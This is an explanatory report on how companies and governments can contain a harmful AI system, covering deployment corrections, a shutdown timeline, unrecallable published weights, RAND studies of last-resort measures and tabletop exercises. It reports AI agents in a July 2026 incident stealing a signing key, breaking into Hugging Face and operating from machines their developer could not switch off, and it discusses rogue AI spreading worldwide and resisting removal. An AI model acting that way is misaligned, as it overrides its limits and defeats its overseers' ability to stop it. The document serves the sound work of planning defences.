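The G7 aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of sequencing a new virus. The first COVID-19 vaccination outside a trial took place on 8 December 2020, about 11 months after the virus was sequenced. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimate that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths over the following year, so an earlier start could have saved many more people.

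In Rio de Janeiro, 28,215 people had died of COVID-19 by the time vaccination began. *Impacts of a delayed and slow-paced vaccination on cases and deaths* estimates that starting 30 days sooner and vaccinating about 25% faster would have prevented roughly 31,700 later deaths, or 45% of those expected at the slower pace.

But the 100 days start only after someone has found and sequenced the virus, and they end before most people get a dose. At the Rio model's benchmark pace of 0.4% of the population a day, vaccinating half the population takes another 125 days. Supply can also fall short, as it did in 2021, when the world missed the World Health Organization's target of vaccinating 40% of people by the end of the year.

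The virus keeps spreading in the meantime. If infections double every three days, they double 33 times in 100 days, enough in theory for one case to reach everyone on Earth. If isolation, masks and distancing slow the doubling time to 20 days, infections grow only 32-fold. So even a fast vaccine depends on a cruder measure that is ready on the first day. AI responders likewise need a measure they can take in the first hour, such as disconnecting a machine, while engineers spend days or weeks on a lasting repair.

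### Six ways to respond to a harmful AI system

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives an early list of such measures for companies that let customers use a model over the internet while keeping control of the model itself. These companies can restrict particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove capabilities, forbid certain uses or shut the model down. The table adds revoking credentials and patching, which matter when an AI agent breaks into other systems. Its times are rough judgements, counted from the decision to act.

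| Action | Who controls it | Time needed | Main cost | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block an account | The company hosting the model | Minutes | Some innocent customers lose access | A new account, a stolen one or a different model |
| Restrict a capability | The company hosting the model | Minutes for a filter, weeks for retraining | Legitimate users lose the capability too | Disguised requests |
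| Withdraw a model | The company hosting the model | Hours to days | Services that depend on it break | Copies held elsewhere |
| Revoke credentials | Whoever issued them | Minutes for each known credential | Legitimate programs stop until they get new ones | Credentials nobody knows are stolen |
| Stop a computing cluster | The operator of the machines | Minutes to hours | All other work on the cluster stops | Copies running elsewhere |
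| Patch the systems under attack | The software's maker, then every owner | Days to years | Testing and downtime | Owners who don't install the patch, and other flaws |

**Blocking an account** is easy, but the developer has to know which account to block. If an attacker uses the model through another firm's app, the developer may see only the app's account, and blocking it cuts off all the app's users. If the developer can't identify the attackers, it can cut off everyone except a list of trusted customers. That fails if attackers can break into the trusted accounts, as O'Brien and colleagues imagine in one scenario.

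**Restricting a capability** often reduces the scale of harm without ending it. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts, which makes it practical to run agents for long periods. A political group then uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers such as emergency services. Such a limit slows a campaign that needs thousands of actions, but it can't stop a single disastrous one. Removing a dangerous skill is harder, because training a model to refuse requests makes it less likely to use the skill but doesn't erase it.

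**Withdrawing a model** was easy when few people relied on it. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay within 16 hours because of offensive messages, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientists whose output included made-up facts, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate to withdraw a model once other businesses have built it into their products, since a sudden withdrawal could lead to deaths in some industries. They recommend warning customers in contracts that a model may be withdrawn, and having simpler systems that customers can fall back on.

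**Revoking credentials** is often up to the victim, because an AI company can't cancel passwords to someone else's servers. Revocation also fails if the intruder can make new credentials, as OpenAI's agents could with the signing key they stole in July 2026. Replacing the key stops this, but also invalidates the legitimate credentials signed with it.

A stolen key can also keep working after the agent that took it is shut down. According to OpenAI, the agents that used this key on 19 July ran on a different model from the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Withdrawing the model behind most of the attack would not have stopped them.

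**Shutting down a computing cluster** stops an agent regardless of which passwords it holds, as long as all its copies run on that cluster. OpenAI's agents ran much of the July attack from a machine at another cloud company, and OpenAI could not switch that machine off. Cleaning up a cluster takes longer than shutting it down. OpenAI wiped the compromised machines it knew about and began rebuilding the whole cluster, along with its database and storage.

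**Patching** is the only one of the six that also protects against attackers using other models. But it doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside, and a persistent agent may look for another flaw. OpenAI's repairs in early July kept its agents off the internet for only about two days. Responders therefore need to stop the agent as well as close the route it used.

The main change since 2023 is that danger can arise before a model is released. O'Brien and colleagues focused on models on sale to customers, but the model behind most of the July attack was unreleased and running in its developer's own tests, so responders had no customer to block. OpenAI is now building a tool to halt evaluations across the company by task, type of agent or type of work.

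Preparation has been slower to change. In 2025, Somani and colleagues were still urging developers to prepare rapid, flexible containment measures. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and research what the field should do next. The experts ranked incident response playbooks third for cost-effectiveness, but did not put them among the ten most important priorities.

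### How long OpenAI took to stop one model

OpenAI's response in July 2026 provides a rare measurement of how long a company takes to shut down a model that it fully controls.

| Date | Step | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July | Responders begin stopping the evaluation | 5.6 hours |
| 20 July | OpenAI blocks all new runs of the evaluation | About a day |
| 23 July | Staff have reported all work using the model family shut down, and the weights are locked | 4 days |
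| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and models derived from it | 6 days |
| 29 July | Staff find and shut down another checkpoint from the family | 10 days |

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from one point in its training. Developers make many of them, and researchers may use them for separate experiments. The checkpoint staff found on 29 July had little traffic, which probably made it easy to overlook.

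OpenAI doesn't explain why it was still stopping training and use two days after staff had reported that all the family's work was shut down. The first report may have missed some jobs or covered only certain kinds of work. Either way, the company needed several attempts to find everything.

Most of the danger had probably passed by then, because OpenAI had stopped the evaluation on the first day and cut off its research machines' network access on the second. The later steps were still necessary, since a forgotten copy could have caused another incident. An up-to-date list of every checkpoint and the machines running it would have shortened the search.

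The search was also easier than it could have been, because OpenAI was looking for its own copies on computers it controlled. If a model had copied itself to machines rented under false names, the search would probably have taken more than ten days.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't cut off their access by blocking an account or switching off a server. The developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone install it. O'Brien and colleagues accept that the restrictions they propose are largely unenforceable for models that can be downloaded.

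The developer can take down the original download page and ask other websites and cloud companies to remove any copies they host. That would put off casual users. But suppose 10,000 people have the weights and 99% of them agree to delete them. The remaining 100 can each make as many perfect copies as they like. Developers face the same problem when weights are stolen.

A published model can also make other models harder to protect. In one of the 2023 scenarios, someone leaks a company's weights, and attackers use the leaked model to write prompts that defeat the filters on a competitor's more capable one. The competitor can't stop the attacks at their source, so it withdraws its own model. It then gets a copy of the leaked model and uses it to train better filters before restoring the service. Defenders can study published weights too, which partly makes up for being unable to recall them.

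After publication, the only defences left are those at the target, and Toner's adaptation buffer is meant to give time to prepare them. The last decision the developer fully controls is whether to publish, which is a preventive decision.

### Three last resorts against an AI that has spread worldwide

If an AI system had copied itself around the world, none of the six ordinary measures would reach every copy. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three extreme measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice. Vermeer assumes that the AI threatens human well-being and the survival of the US government.

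The first is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. The electromagnetic pulse could destroy electronics, but a metal building without windows cuts the pulse's strength tenfold, and nobody knows how much equipment would survive. A single explosion produces a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering even a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Other nuclear powers might mistake them for an attack and retaliate. The pulses could also wreck the power grids that people would need to survive and fight back.

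The second is to shut down the internet, and Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- **Routing.** The large networks that carry most traffic could stop announcing routes to one another. The US government would need control of nearly all of them at once, and many are abroad.
- **Names.** Twelve organisations run the root servers behind the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and nine of them are American. Most lookups would probably fail within a day of a shutdown, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
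- **Cables.** Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of undersea cables would disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private networks would still carry some.

Shutting down the internet would slow the AI's spread but leave existing copies in place. People would have to hunt for these copies without internet access, while hospitals, banks and power companies struggled to operate.

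Vermeer's third option is to use other software against the rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would multiply and use up the computing power the AI needs, while "hunter/killer AI" would find and delete its copies. The hunter could use whole data centres, whereas the rogue AI might have to steal computing power. But a hunter independent enough to succeed might itself escape control. Vermeer considers such tools more likely to work than the other two options, but they are highly speculative.

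He concludes that preventing this situation is most important. His study is preliminary, however, and deliberately excludes local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres. It provides evidence that a worldwide escape would be very hard to reverse, but little evidence about an agent that has reached only a few networks. Better preparation could still help, since governments that had agreed on a plan in advance would have more options than one country acting alone.

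Containment may not last, so Gruetzemacher wants responders to remove the threat before they lift any restrictions. Removing it may be simple when control is lost by accident. If automated systems are reacting to one another too fast for people to follow, an automatic circuit breaker can separate them and end the problem. An AI that resists might survive the separation, so he recommends a planned series of increasingly severe measures for that case.

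### What officials wanted and did not have

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that RAND ran on such a crisis, starting in spring 2025. Participants played senior US officials advising the president. They first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, but not who was responsible. A week later in the story, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and spread worldwide, and were now taking over factories.

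In the first stage, the right response depended on who or what was behind the attack. Participants thought that an attack by China would be an act of war, but that a rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China. They could not prepare for both at once, but they identified steps that made sense whichever it was, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

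In all four exercises, participants wanted to switch off the machines most at risk, but they did not know which ones and thought the government had little ability to switch them off. Private companies own many of the machines, and some of the manufacturers are abroad. Participants also wanted to attack the AI but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. One group pointed out that the AI might have compromised the communications they needed to organise any response.

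The exercises show what participants asked for under pressure, but they did not test whether it would have worked. Participants had no time to prepare, and the scenario assumed that the AI had spread before they knew it existed. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former US officials, and one group was mostly junior analysts. Vermeer helped write both RAND studies, so they are not fully independent evidence. Smith and colleagues plan further exercises in which participants may have some of the missing tools, which would better test how much those tools help.

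### Which harms leave something to repair

AI harms fall into three groups according to what responders can still do once they know about them.

| Group | Examples | What a response can achieve | Position it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | An agent deletes files that have a backup; a faulty update makes a model give bad answers | Restore the earlier state | Monitoring and response can provide most of the safety |
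| Containable but not reversible | An intruder copies private data; a faulty medical system injures patients | Stop further losses and compensate victims | Detection is one prepared layer among several |
| Neither | Someone publishes the weights of a dangerous model; an AI spreads worldwide and resists removal | Limit some of the consequences | Prevention has to come first |

Preparation can change which group a harm belongs to. Backups make deleted files recoverable, and Gruetzemacher's physical switches might make it possible to stop some losses of control. The first position therefore depends on work done before the incident, even for the harms that suit it best.

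The size of a harm matters as well as its permanence. The customer who lost a place on the Australian gym's waiting list suffered a permanent harm, but one too small to justify banning AI assistants. The case for putting prevention first applies only to harms that are both irreversible and very large.

Published weights are a harder case than the table shows. The release is permanent, but the damage depends on what the model can do and how well its targets are protected. If a model's main danger is that it writes convincing fraudulent emails, banks and email providers can contain much of the damage. If it can guide a novice through making a contagious pathogen, defenders may have no effective response ready in time. Toner's argument against permanent restrictions is strongest when defenders can contain the damage, as with fraud. For a model that could help someone make a pathogen, the argument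 depends on defenders being prepared before the weights are public.

An incident can also belong to more than one group. After the July attack, Hugging Face could rebuild its servers and replace its passwords, but it could not undo the copying of its private source code.
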